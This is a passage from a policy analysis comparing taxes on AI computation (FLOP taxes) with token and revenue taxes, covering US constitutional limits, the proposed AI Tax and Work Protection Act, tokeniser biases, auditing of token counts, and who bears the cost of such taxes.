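American states have less freedom than Congress to design these taxes. Under the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady*, a state tax on interstate business must apply to activity substantially connected to the state, cover only the state's fair share of activity that crosses state lines, avoid discriminating against interstate commerce, and be fairly related to the services the state provides. A tax on electricity used inside Virginia passes that test fairly easily. A state tax on a resident developer for training a model elsewhere would be harder to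 defend.

The federal Internet Tax Freedom Act also bars states from imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. A tax on AI services sold online could be challenged if similar services sold in other ways were exempt. Ramzanali cautions that the authority for some AI taxes is contested and that some localities would need their state's permission to impose them.

ALEC's model bill would add another limit in any state that passed it. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance drafted the bill, ALEC members adopted it in July 2025, and the Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) gives the full text. The bill bans any tax "specifically on the computing power used in the development or operation" of AI. It counts energy consumption as a measure of computing power, so a state probably couldn't avoid the ban by taxing AI companies' kilowatt-hours instead of their FLOP.

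Virginia's tax might survive such a law because it covers data centres of all kinds. Opponents could still argue that data centres now do so much AI work that the tax singles out AI. A sales tax on all cloud computing would be safer, but hospitals and shops that rent ordinary servers would also pay it.

The model bill would do little to restrain a later state legislature, which can normally repeal an ordinary statute or pass a tax that overrides it. It would restrain cities and counties more, because they can't repeal state law. It would not affect the Salinas or Wyden proposals, because a state can't stop Congress from imposing a federal tax. On federal taxes, the bill only urges Congress to ban discriminatory ones on AI.

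## FLOP taxes compared with taxes on tokens and AI revenue

A government could tax what AI companies sell instead of inputs such as electricity, chips and cloud time. It could tax the tokens that customers use or take a share of revenue. AI companies already count tokens and bill customers, so neither tax needs a utilisation figure. But both taxes would miss a lot of AI computation, because it never leads to a sale.

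### The token tax proposed by Irwin, Wu and Barez

Irwin and colleagues define a token tax as a surcharge on inference at the point of sale. They would set it as a percentage of what the provider bills for tokens. At a rate of 10 per cent, a provider would owe 10 cents on every dollar of tokens it sold.

The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Irwin and colleagues adopt this rule from Korinek and Lockwood to avoid discouraging investment in AI.

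The exemption fits poorly with their main purpose, which is to make up for the revenue and living standards lost when AI replaces workers. Most of that replacement happens inside firms. The insurer that replaced 300 claims handlers with a language model would owe nothing because its tokens are a business input, while someone planning a holiday with a chatbot would pay the tax. Some politicians want to tax corporate use more heavily than personal use. Tom Steyer proposed a token tax as a candidate for governor of California. It would cover large-scale corporate use and not consumers, according to a campaign statement reported by Bloomberg Government. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) called for a higher rate on AI used by big corporations than by individuals.

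Irwin and colleagues compare seven taxes on three measures in a table. They rate both the FLOP tax and the token tax as dependent on use and highly auditable, but they rate the risk to innovation as "high" for the FLOP tax and "low" for the token tax.

The low rating depends largely on the exemption for business use. Irwin and colleagues give no separate reason for the high rating, and a government could also refund a FLOP tax to business customers. To that extent, the table compares a tax with an exemption to one without. Irwin and colleagues also concede that research on where innovative firms locate poses "considerable challenges" for any plan to raise the cost of inference, which is hard to reconcile with a low rating.

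Their audit has three stages, and the cloud company that runs the model would carry it out:

1. The cloud company compares the AI company's reported tokens with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard rate based on the average number of tokens that such a model uses.
3. If that fails too, the AI company has to open its model and records to an outside auditor.

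Irwin and colleagues call the first two stages "unsolved problems" and say the third would be necessary for now. They also expect the third to be much harder to write into law, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. The high auditability rating therefore applies to a system that researchers have yet to build.

The idea of standard rates comes from Norway's taxation of oil. If a certain kind of model averages 750 tokens per query, a company that reported a suspiciously low 300 would pay tax on 750. This works better for oil, because barrels are much alike and have a market price. Queries vary far more. The FinOps Foundation, an industry group for managing technology spending, reports that reasoning and agent work uses five to thirty times more tokens per task. A standard rate would overcharge a service that gives short answers, and a service that gives long ones would have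 no reason to report more than the average.

### What happens when models become more efficient

Irwin and colleagues' main argument against the FLOP tax is that it falls when models become more efficient, even if their output is the same. They imagine a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If its developer finds a way to produce the same tokens with half the computation, the FLOP tax halves, although the website is worth as much as before and replaces as much human work. They argue that the token tax stays the same because the number of tokens hasn't changed.

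That would be true of a fixed charge per token, but Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the price. If Fernhill charges an average of $5 per million tokens, a 2 per cent token tax comes to 10 cents per million, compared with 4 cents for the FLOP tax. The table shows what happens to both taxes, and to a fixed charge that also starts at 10 cents, when costs fall.

| Change | Price per million tokens | FLOP tax | 2 per cent token tax | Fixed charge per token |
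|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | 4 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Half the FLOP per token, same price | $5.00 | 2 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Half the FLOP per token, half the price | $2.50 | 2 cents | 5 cents | 10 cents |
| Same FLOP per token, cheaper chips, half the price | $2.50 | 4 cents | 5 cents | 10 cents |

The argument holds if Fernhill keeps the savings as profit, but if competition forces it to halve its price, the percentage tax shrinks exactly as much as the FLOP tax. When the savings come from cheaper chips, only the FLOP tax stays constant.

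Recent prices suggest that AI companies pass on much of their savings, though unevenly. The FinOps Foundation finds that list prices per token are still falling, but more slowly than before and mostly for basic models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve had asked whether customers would keep paying extra for the newest models while prices for older ones fell towards the cost of running them. If this happens, a percentage tax will keep raising substantial revenue from the newest models but less and less from the rest.

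Growth in token use has outweighed gains in efficiency. According to an analysis by the consultancy Bain, reported by Fortune (2026), the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number used rose 5.5-fold. Revenue from a fixed charge per token would therefore have risen 5.5-fold, and revenue from a percentage tax about 2.75-fold. Revenue from a FLOP tax would also have risen 2.75-fold if the computation per token had halved.

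The website example also assumes that the job always takes 1,000 tokens. A better model might write the same site in 500, which would halve the tax even with a fixed charge per token, or it might use 10,000 tokens to reason first. The number of tokens therefore doesn't measure the work that AI replaces any more reliably than the number of operations does.

### Why tokens are an uneven unit

Each AI company designs its own tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, and some tokenisers pack more text into each token than others. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.7 and 4.8 models averaged 3.1 characters of English per token, compared with about 4.2 to 4.8 for other models. The same English text therefore took 35 to 55 per cent more tokens on the Claude models, and would have incurred proportionally more tax under a fixed charge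 per token.

The differences are much larger in other languages. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) reports that a text in Tamil needs 7.65 times as many tokens as the same text in English with Llama 3's tokeniser, but only 1.47 times as many with the one for Google's Gemma 3. Token counts for the same computer code differ by at most 21 per cent between tokenisers. Newer tokenisers can narrow the gap between human languages. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), Hindi took 4.78 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's tokeniser for GPT-4 and 1.57 times as many with the one for GPT-4o.

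A FLOP tax has the same problem. If a text in Tamil becomes 7.65 times as many tokens as its English version, the model performs roughly 7.65 times as many operations to read it. The extra tax at least reflects extra computation, but a Tamil speaker would still pay more than an English speaker for the same help.

Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different languages. They worry less about differences between tokenisers because they expect the tax to encourage companies to design more efficient ones. But with a fixed charge per token, a company could enlarge its tokeniser's vocabulary until common phrases counted as single tokens, and report fewer tokens for the same text.

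Counting bytes instead of tokens would introduce a different bias between languages. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) found that Bangla used fewer tokens per byte than English but twice as many per character, because each Bangla character takes an average of 2.64 bytes to store. Senator Kelly's bill defines its unit as 10 kilobytes of data, so the tax on a Bangla character would be about 2.6 times the tax on a plain English letter.

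Hidden reasoning can affect a token tax even more than language does, because customers often pay for reasoning they never see. *Two Emojis of Difference* tested eight AI systems on responding with emojis. Seven used between 1.4 and 4.4 billed tokens per emoji, while Grok-4-Fast, a reasoning model from xAI, used 124. A per-token tax on Grok-4-Fast's answers would be at least 28 times as high per emoji as on the others', and customers couldn't tell why from the visible answers.

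A token tax is harder to apply to images than to text. A model that accepts images usually cuts each one into patches and treats them as tokens, so the count depends on the image's resolution and the company's own rules. Some image generators start from random noise and refine the whole image in repeated passes, without producing tokens one after another. A tax written for text would need a conversion rate for these generators, whereas a FLOP tax could count their operations directly.

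A fixed charge would also be the same for small and large models. Fernhill's 20-billion-parameter student model needs a tenth as many FLOP per token as its 200-billion-parameter teacher. If the student sold for 50 cents per million tokens, a tenth of the teacher's price, a fixed charge of 10 cents would add 20 per cent to the student's price and only 2 per cent to the teacher's. Customers would have a reason to choose the larger model even for simple jobs. The FLOP tax would add 0.8 per cent to both prices.

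The level of a fixed charge is also easy to misjudge. Steyer proposed "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data but did not specify an amount, according to Bloomberg Government. At Fernhill's price, a token costs 0.0005 cents. If the unit were a token, a charge of even 0.01 cents would be 20 times that price.

Neither token counts nor FLOP counts fully measure the resources AI uses. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculates that the cost of producing an output token falls by a factor of 22.5 when a chip serves 70 requests at once instead of one. The chip performs about as many operations per token but spends less time waiting for data. A tax on electricity or chip-hours would come closer to measuring this difference in cost.

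### How well outsiders can check a token count

To count tokens independently, an auditor needs the text and the company's tokeniser. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* left out Claude and Google's Gemini because neither has a public tokeniser. Even with the tokeniser, the count may be ambiguous, because a model might produce "Morocco" as a single token and the company could bill for three shorter tokens that spell it.

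*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test for this kind of overcharging. The auditor sends the company questions, as a customer would, and estimates how many tokens the model would normally use to write each answer. The auditor flags the company once there is enough evidence that the reported counts are consistently higher than these estimates. In experiments, the test detected false reports within about 70 answers while keeping the risk of wrongly accusing an honest company below 5 per cent. But the auditor needs access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. For a private model, that access belongs to the third stage of the audit that Irwin and colleagues propose.

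Hidden reasoning is harder to check because the auditor can't see the text. *CoIn* (2025) gives a trusted third party digital fingerprints of the hidden tokens and reports detecting inflated counts up to 94.7 per cent of the time. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates the length of the reasoning from the question and answer alone. In *Token Inflation* (2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues found all three methods they examined unreliable against a dishonest company, because the evidence comes from the company under audit. They concluded that only proof from outside the company's control would be enough.

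This research is about companies that overstate token counts to their customers. A company evading a token tax would understate them to the government, and its tax return would then not match its customers' bills. If Fernhill sold $1.8 billion of tokens a year and declared $900 million, an auditor could find the rest in its bank records. Many of the missing payments would also appear on the tax returns of business customers that deduct their AI bills.

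A percentage tax therefore needs few of the technical measures that Irwin and colleagues describe. The auditor has to check revenue rather than token counts, unless different languages or models have different rates. The exemption for businesses would create more work. Households don't usually deduct their chatbot subscriptions, so the taxed sales would have the fewest independent records. A company could also try to report household customers as businesses.

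A fixed charge per token would depend on the token count. Because the taxpayer supplies that count, an auditor would have much the same difficulty verifying it as verifying utilisation under a FLOP tax.

### Which country collects the money

A FLOP tax normally goes to the country where the chips are, while a token tax goes to the country where the customers are. Suppose Fernhill runs its chips in the United States and makes a tenth of its sales, about $180 million a year, to customers in Argentina. A 2 per cent Argentine token tax would raise about $3.7 million. An Argentine FLOP tax on domestic data centres would raise nothing from Fernhill, while an American one would raise about $15 million from its inference and another $6 million from training.

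Irwin and colleagues consider this a main advantage of token taxes. A few rich countries hold most of the advanced chips and host most of the leading AI companies. Other countries may lose payroll tax revenue as their employers adopt AI, but they have few data centres to tax.

Fernhill couldn't avoid the Argentine tax by moving the chips. Faivre and Cen note that consumption is harder to relocate than computation. But a multinational customer might still buy tokens through an office in a low-tax country and share access with staff elsewhere, so the law would have to define where a business uses AI, as value-added tax rules already do for other online services.

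A token tax would also face more resistance from abroad. Irwin and colleagues point to European taxes on digital services, which fell largely on American companies and led the United States to threaten tariffs. They suggest that groups of countries act together, because the EU, for example, has enough customers to enforce its rules. A FLOP tax on domestic data centres is less likely to start a trade dispute, but companies could avoid it more easily by moving abroad.

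### Training, internal use and self-hosted models

Fernhill's training run accounts for 29 per cent of its first-year FLOP, and a token tax would not apply to any of it. Faivre and Cen identify this as a major gap in taxes on tokens or on access to models. Customers might eventually cover the cost of training through token prices, and so pay some tax on it, but a model that never reaches the market would not be taxed at all.

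A lot of inference also takes place without a sale. Models write practice answers during reinforcement learning, and an AI company can use its own model to write software or run experiments. It might also offer a free chatbot, from which a tax charged as a percentage of the price would raise nothing. A FLOP tax would cover all this work at the same rate as paid inference.

A token tax could also miss companies that run a model themselves. The insurer could download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, and run it on rented chips, paying for chip-hours but never receiving a bill for tokens. To find such users, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. A government would use the same kinds of tools to enforce a FLOP tax, so the token tax offers no advantage in auditing these companies.

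Faivre and Cen doubt that a low tax would drive many ordinary businesses to develop their own AI, because doing so is expensive. If the insurer spent $2 million a year on tokens, a 2 per cent tax would cost it $40,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for one engineer. The incentive would be stronger for a technology company that already employed engineers and spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on tokens.

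### Taxes on AI revenue

A government could instead tax AI companies' sales, without counting FLOP or tokens. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a 3 per cent federal tax on revenue from the use of models, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Fernhill sells about $1.8 billion of tokens a year, so it would owe roughly $55 million.

When a company sells all its AI by the token, a revenue tax is the same as a percentage tax on the price of tokens. The two taxes differ when customers pay by subscription or by the picture, or buy AI as part of another product. A revenue tax covers all these sales without converting them into tokens, but bundles cause disputes. If an office software company adds an AI assistant and raises its monthly price from $20 to $25, the law has to specify whether the tax applies to $5, $25 or something in between.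 The company might cut the listed price of the assistant and charge more for the spreadsheet. A free chatbot raises a similar problem if its revenue comes from advertisers.

A revenue tax takes the same share of every company's sales, whereas a FLOP tax takes a larger share from companies that charge lower prices. The FLOP tax on Fernhill's inference comes to 0.8 per cent of its revenue. A rival that sold tokens from an equally large model at half the price would pay 1.6 per cent.

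Casar prefers a tax on AI sales to one on profits because it would raise money even if employers laid off workers before AI companies became profitable. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, he added that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, while revenue from an AI tax would grow as companies used more AI.

Several supporters want the rate to offset the payroll tax that employers save when they automate a job. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg suggests a 10 per cent surcharge on token charges, which he says would roughly match employers' payroll taxes. Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, says the company would be willing to pay. He wants the government to save the money for displaced workers and decide later how to spend it.

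A token tax set at the same rate as payroll tax would raise less revenue, because employers automate partly to spend less. Suppose the insurer's 300 claims handlers each earned $60,000. At 10 per cent, the insurer paid $1.8 million a year in payroll tax. If the tokens that replaced them cost $2 million a year, a 10 per cent surcharge would raise $200,000. The government would need a 90 per cent rate to recover the full $1.8 million.

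### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar introduced H.R. 10044 on 6 August 2026. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), describes the bill's purpose as taxing "artificial intelligence token usage" and creating a Work Protection Administration within the Department of Labor. The bill's sponsors want this agency to fund jobs in areas such as construction, child care and care for older people.

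Under the bill, which is known as a token tax, a company would pay the higher of two amounts rather than a fixed charge per token. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, gives the first as 2 per cent of the fair market value of the tokens processed. The second is 3 per cent of what the company receives for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies. Including those transactions would make it harder for a company to avoid tax by selling AI cheaply to its own subsidiary. The tax would apply to certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large general-purpose models, and it would exclude some research and non-profit uses.

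If Fernhill's tokens are worth what customers pay for them, the first amount is about $37 million and the second about $55 million. Fernhill would pay $55 million, and the bill would work as a revenue tax.

The token calculation would produce the larger bill only if the value of the tokens were more than one and a half times the company's revenue. If Fernhill used half its tokens internally, for example, it would owe $27 million on revenue of about $910 million, but $37 million on the $1.8 billion value of all the tokens it processed. That assumes unsold tokens count. PRIA refers to tokens "processed", which could include them. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, refers to the tokens that companies sell. If only sold tokens count, the token calculation would matter mainly when a company sold them far below their market value.

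The tax authority would also have to determine that value. This is fairly easy for a model with a public price, but much harder for one that a company uses only internally.

Both rates depend on U-4, a US measure of unemployment that includes people who want a job but have given up looking because they think none is available. The rates of 2 and 3 per cent apply while U-4 is at or below 5 per cent, and they rise as U-4 climbs above that. Casar wants the jobs programme to grow when more people need it. But U-4 also rises in recessions unrelated to AI, so AI companies could face higher tax rates just as their customers were cutting spending. And if AI never causes mass unemployment, companies would still owe tax at the starting rates.

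According to Casar's office, the bill would also tax a company that runs an open-weight model itself, if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. The insurer would presumably owe tax if it dismissed its 300 claims handlers and ran an open-weight model instead. If it kept them all and used the model to help them work faster, it might owe nothing. If it dismissed nobody but stopped replacing people who left, an official would have to decide whether it owed tax. A FLOP tax would charge the same amount in all three cases.

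Casar originally proposed counting both tokens and computing power. In The American Prospect in May 2026, he argued that companies might manipulate their token counts, so the tax should also account for the computation used to train and run the models. His bill in August paired tokens with revenue instead. He told the New York Times that taxing the higher of the two would stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token". His office did not explain in its announcement why he dropped computing power.

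Revenue is easier to audit, but it misses training and internal use, which a measure of computing power would have covered. It also isn't clear that revenue solves the problem Casar described. Leddy reports that the bill defines tokens broadly, as discrete units of data. Redefining the token would seriously undermine only a fixed charge per token. If a company doubled the amount of text in each token, it would probably double the price too, so a tax set as a percentage of the tokens' value would raise the same amount.

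The bill has not come to a vote. Casar introduced it with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, and Ro Khanna joined as a sponsor on 20 August. The bill went to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means.

### Hybrid designs

Irwin and colleagues see no conflict between the two taxes and welcome proposals to combine them. They suggest a hybrid could use the easier enforcement of a FLOP tax while letting countries with few data centres tax the AI they use.

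One way to do this is to tax training by the FLOP and inference by its price. If the training tax had an allowance of 10^25 FLOP, Fernhill would owe $5 million for its training run and about $37 million a year under a 2 per cent token tax. No operation would fall under both taxes, and a developer would pay tax on training a large model even if it never released the model. However, someone would have to separate training from inference, and inference that the company ran for its own use would remain untaxed.

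Casar's original idea could instead become a minimum tax. A company would calculate a token tax on its sales and a FLOP tax on all its computation, then pay whichever was higher. In its first year, Fernhill would pay the $37 million token tax because it exceeds the $21 million FLOP tax. If it sold only half its tokens and used the rest internally, the token tax would fall to about $18 million and it would pay the FLOP tax. A laboratory that sold nothing would also pay the FLOP tax. This design closes the gap for internal use without requiring anyone to separate training from inference, but a company that sold enough AI would pay nothing extra for training.

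Faivre and Cen describe a related combination of a tax on the use of AI services and a tax on data centres. The data-centre tax would reduce the incentive to run models in-house to avoid the tax on services. It could be a charge on electricity, and Virginia already collects one, so a new federal token tax would create a hybrid there without further legislation.

Collecting both figures would also let auditors check one against the other. The 365 trillion tokens Fernhill sells each year should take about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to process. If the company reported that much inference computation but only half the tokens, it would have to explain what the rest of the computation was for. The check would catch only large discrepancies, because the FLOP figure depends on an uncertain utilisation rate. It would also require Fernhill to disclose how many parameters its model uses.

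A minimum tax would be harder to run across borders. If Argentina taxed Fernhill's tokens and the United States taxed its FLOP, each government would know only one of the two amounts being compared. The United States could subtract the Argentine tax from its own, but it would then lose revenue whenever another country raised its token tax. If it didn't, Fernhill would pay both taxes on the tokens it sold in Argentina.

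## Who would bear the cost, and the case against taxing an input

Whichever company owes a FLOP tax, most of the cost ends up with whoever has the fewest alternatives.

### From the chip maker to the worker

In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small tax is

*s* / (*s* + *d*),

where *s* is the percentage by which sellers expand supply when the price rises by 1 per cent, and *d* is the percentage by which buyers cut back.

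Fernhill pays $1.39 for 10^18 FLOP of chip time, and the tax on that computation is $0.10. Over the next few months nobody can add many chips, so *s* is close to zero and the chip owners bear the tax. They can't charge more without leaving chips idle, so Fernhill still pays $1.39 in total and the owner keeps $1.29. The owner keeps the chips running because an hour of chip time still brings in about $1.86 after tax and uses perhaps 12 cents of electricity. Over several years, owners can respond by buying fewer chips. If *s* is then 4 and *d* is 1, buyers bear four-fifths of the tax, so Fernhill pays $1.47 and the owner receives $1.37.

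The market for rented computing power swung from shortage to glut during 2026. During the shortage, a new tax would have come mostly out of cloud companies' margins. In a deep enough glut, rental prices would fall towards running costs and owners would start switching machines off, so customers would bear more of the tax. Fixed-price contracts would delay both effects.

Chip owners can also pass some of the cost back to the chip maker. The tax on a chip running at 40 per cent utilisation would be about $5,000 over four years, so the chip would be worth about $5,000 less to a buyer. A monopolist with straight-line demand and a constant cost per chip would cut its price by half the tax, from $30,000 to $27,500. Nvidia has competitors, but few enough for this to be a reasonable first guess. But if chips are so scarce that the maker already sells every one for less than buyers would pay, it has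 no reason to cut its price, and buyers bear the whole $5,000.

A dominant chip maker may earn an economic rent, meaning a return above what it needs to stay in business and keep investing. Korinek and Lockwood consider rents good to tax because the company would make the chips anyway. A FLOP tax would reach those rents only indirectly, and a tax on excess profits would be more direct.

Fernhill owes 4 cents in inference tax on tokens that it sells for $5. If its rivals owe the same, the price can rise to about $5.04, but if some of them use untaxed chips, Fernhill will have to absorb part of the tax. The insurer that spends $2 million a year on tokens would pay at most about $16,000 more.

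The tax is far too small to save the jobs of the insurer's 300 claims handlers, whose wages came to $18 million a year. It would have to be more than a thousand times higher to cancel out the insurer's savings from automation. A small tax protects only workers who already cost about as much as the AI that would replace them.

Other workers would lose from the tax because computers make them more productive. Albrecht argues that a tax on computing equipment eventually lowers wages. Investors who can put their money elsewhere won't accept a lower return, so they build fewer data centres until the return recovers. Workers then earn less because they have less equipment to work with. This argument is persuasive about an engineer who uses AI to test designs, but less so about a claims handler who competes with it.

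### How a tax on an input changes production

Economists' main objection to a FLOP tax is that it changes how companies produce goods and services. For example, a mortgage lender can check an application with a language model, which uses $10 of computation, or send it to a bureau whose staff charge $10.50. Without the tax, the lender chooses the model. A 7 per cent tax on computation raises the cost of the model to $10.70, so the lender switches to the bureau. The government collects nothing, and each check costs 50 cents more than it did before the tax. A tax on the mortgage would apply whichever method the lender used, so the lender would keep using the model.

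In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees turned this idea into a general result known as production efficiency, which says that a government should tax final purchases, not the things businesses use to produce them. The result assumes that the government can tax final purchases freely and that prices reflect all the costs of production. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

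Taxes on inputs also accumulate as goods pass from one business to the next. Drug companies, weather services and accountants would pay more for computation, and so would charge their customers more. Albrecht likens this to a 10 per cent tariff on car parts, which he says can become a 30 per cent tax on the finished car. But a FLOP tax would build up less than many input taxes, because it applies only once to each operation. If $100 of computation were sold three times and nobody added anything to it, a 7 per cent tax on every sale would raise the price to about $122.50, while a 7 per cent tax on the computation alone would raise it to $107. But businesses couldn't reclaim that $7, as they can with value-added tax, and any firm that set its prices as a percentage above cost would pass on more than $7.

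The objection can hold even when machines make some workers poorer. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) models the US economy with robots and AI displacing unskilled workers. In that model, the best long-run tax on this equipment is zero, because the harm from lost investment would outweigh the benefit of redistributing the revenue.

That answer depends on how the model adds up gains and losses. It weights each group's percentage gain by the group's size, so large gains for skilled workers and owners can outweigh losses for displaced workers. Nakatani and Miyamoto acknowledge that the reforms they favour can leave these workers worse off. They also compare only long-run outcomes, which leaves out the years when people are losing their jobs.

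### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood ask what governments should tax as AI takes over more of the work. They start with an economy in which capital earns a share α of income and workers earn the rest. If the government taxes wages at a rate τ, people work less. With ε as the measure of how strongly they respond, revenue is proportional to

τ × (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)).

The first factor grows with the tax rate, but the second shrinks because people work less and output falls. Revenue peaks at τ = 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying that rate by labour's share of income, 1 − α, gives the maximum revenue from labour taxes as a share of output, (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

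With ε at 0.5, the revenue-maximising tax rate climbs from 77 to 95 per cent as α rises from 0.4 to 0.9, but revenue shrinks as a share of output because wages make up less of the economy's income. All US taxes together come to about 25 per cent of output. By this formula, labour taxes could not raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood point out that output might grow so much that wages, and the tax on them, still rose in dollar terms.

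In their first stage, people earn less and less from work but still do most of the consuming. The government should then rely mainly on taxing consumption. A constant 25 per cent tax on spending is equivalent to a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 per cent levy on existing wealth. The spending tax takes the same share whether people spend their money now or in ten years, so it doesn't discourage saving. A yearly tax on the ordinary return to capital does discourage saving, because people lose more of their return the longer they wait to spend.

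Korinek and Lockwood class a compute tax as a tax on capital. They prove that a government in their model could abolish such a tax, raise the consumption tax instead and leave nobody worse off. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that differences in their earning power never change. Some tax on capital becomes worthwhile if evasion limits how high the consumption tax can go, so a compute tax is only a fallback at this stage.

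In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the output and also use much of it themselves, for instance to build more data centres and power plants. A consumption tax misses the output that AI systems use, since no person consumes it. The government then has to tax the AI systems' capital directly, and Korinek and Lockwood see a larger role for compute taxes at this stage. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, where cutting more today leaves less to grow.

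In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 per cent. The tax applies to everything the AI systems have left after their own spending. With different assumptions about people's preferences and a 20 per cent return on capital, the best rate is about 11 per cent. By coincidence, the ten-cent FLOP tax would also come to about 4 per cent of the price of a busy $30,000 chip each year.

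In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, argues that taxing capital is less radical than this framework suggests, because most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits. He thinks these taxes help citizens see the economic system as legitimate, and that this can be worth more than the investment they discourage. The benefit would be greater if AI had made its owners enormously rich. His argument supports taxing those owners, but a tax on profits would do so more directly than a tax on operations.

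Weinzierl is also puzzled by the second stage, and asks why AI systems that were no longer under human control would let people tax them. He is more worried about people who lose their jobs in the first stage. In Korinek and Lockwood's model everyone receives an equal payment, but Weinzierl would consider using the consumption tax to subsidise work, including work that people find meaningful but that pays little today.

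### Objections and replies

Reason Foundation objects to taxing computation like cigarettes, which many states tax partly to reduce smoking. It argues that less computation would mean less medical research, translation and engineering. It adds that nobody knows enough about an economy run by AI to start rewriting the tax code for it.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, similarly argues that a tax would slow the spread of AI, especially among small firms, when AI could speed up productivity growth. Official projections put US productivity growth at only 1.4 per cent a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with rates that often topped 3 per cent in the 1960s.

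ITIF also disputes that the tax base is in danger. It calculates that labour's share of income, at about 57 per cent, would have to drop by 5 percentage points in one year for tax revenue to fall. Over the past 73 years, the share has declined by about 0.1 per cent a year. But if the share fell by one point a year for a decade, revenue could fall well behind the growth of the economy and of public spending without ever dropping from one year to the next. The historical record is also weak evidence about a technology that might replace workers much faster than earlier ones did.

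ITIF accepts that governments may need new revenue. In *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), it is open to rethinking taxes on profits, capital gains and consumption, but not to taxing the use of AI.

One reply to these critics is that the tax system already favours machines. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argue that US taxes are biased towards capital and so encourage too much automation. Even Albrecht accepts a version of this point from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who observes that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one with the same revenue and 1,000 machines. Korinek and Lockwood add that companies can often deduct their interest payments and also deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out, so the effective tax on equipment bought with borrowed money can fall below zero.

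The mortgage example changes if the bureau's $10.50 consists of wages plus a 10 per cent payroll tax, because the wages are then only about $9.55. Before tax, the staff cost less than the model's $10 of computation, so the lender chooses the model only because of the payroll tax. A 7 per cent compute tax would reverse that choice and save 45 cents of real cost.

Cutting the payroll tax would also correct the imbalance, and Albrecht prefers it because, unlike a compute tax, it wouldn't make weather forecasts or drug research more expensive. But payroll taxes raise $1.8 trillion a year in the United States, so cutting them would reduce revenue, while a compute tax would raise some.

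Another reply is that the price of computation leaves out some of the harm it does. If $10 of computation added 60 cents to the neighbours' electricity bills, its true cost would be $10.60, and the lender ought to use the bureau. Korinek and Lockwood's case against compute taxes is about raising revenue, and they say they don't analyse harms of this kind or the risk of catastrophe. The reply works only if the tax matches the harm, and a uniform charge per operation is a poor match for strain on local grids.

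Lost wages could also justify a tax. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showing that, when it is costly to compensate displaced workers, taxing the technology that replaces them can steer inventors towards tools that make workers more productive. They think similar reasoning applies to compute taxes. But a FLOP tax would be the same for a model that replaces a nurse as for an equally large one that helps her, so it would discourage both kinds of invention unless the law could distinguish between them.

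### What happened when South Korea cut its robot subsidy

The closest evidence on how firms would respond to a FLOP tax comes from South Korea's cut to its tax credit for automation. Until 2018, the credit was worth 7 per cent of automation spending for small firms, 5 per cent for medium-sized firms and 3 per cent for large ones. The government then cut it to 3 per cent for medium-sized firms and 1 per cent for large ones, and left the rate for small firms unchanged. A medium-sized firm that bought $100,000 of robots therefore received $2,000 less in credit than before.

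*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) used this change as a natural experiment. The later version, in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026), uses data from 2014 to 2021. Robot installations in Korean industries fell by about 30 per cent relative to the same industries in Japan. Within Korea, they fell more in industries where the cut affected a larger share of firms.

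A 30 per cent fall is a very large response to a two-point change in cost. The comparison with Japan would also reflect anything else that changed in Korea at the time. A new government was raising taxes on large companies, and Braun notes that the reform probably affected what firms expected from future policy.

The study also compared affected firms with similar unaffected ones. It measured investment in all long-lived assets, such as machinery and software, because it lacked data on each firm's robots. Affected firms reduced this investment, as a share of their total assets, by about 3 percentage points. Nearly all of the reduction came from younger, smaller firms that were likely to have trouble raising money. They did not hire more people to make up for it.

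Older and larger firms kept investing but moved away from robots. They employed about 4 per cent more people than similar unaffected firms. Their wage bill hardly changed, which suggests that most of the new jobs were low-paid. In Braun's version, there was no clear effect on employment across all affected firms, although the 2025 abstract reports an increase.

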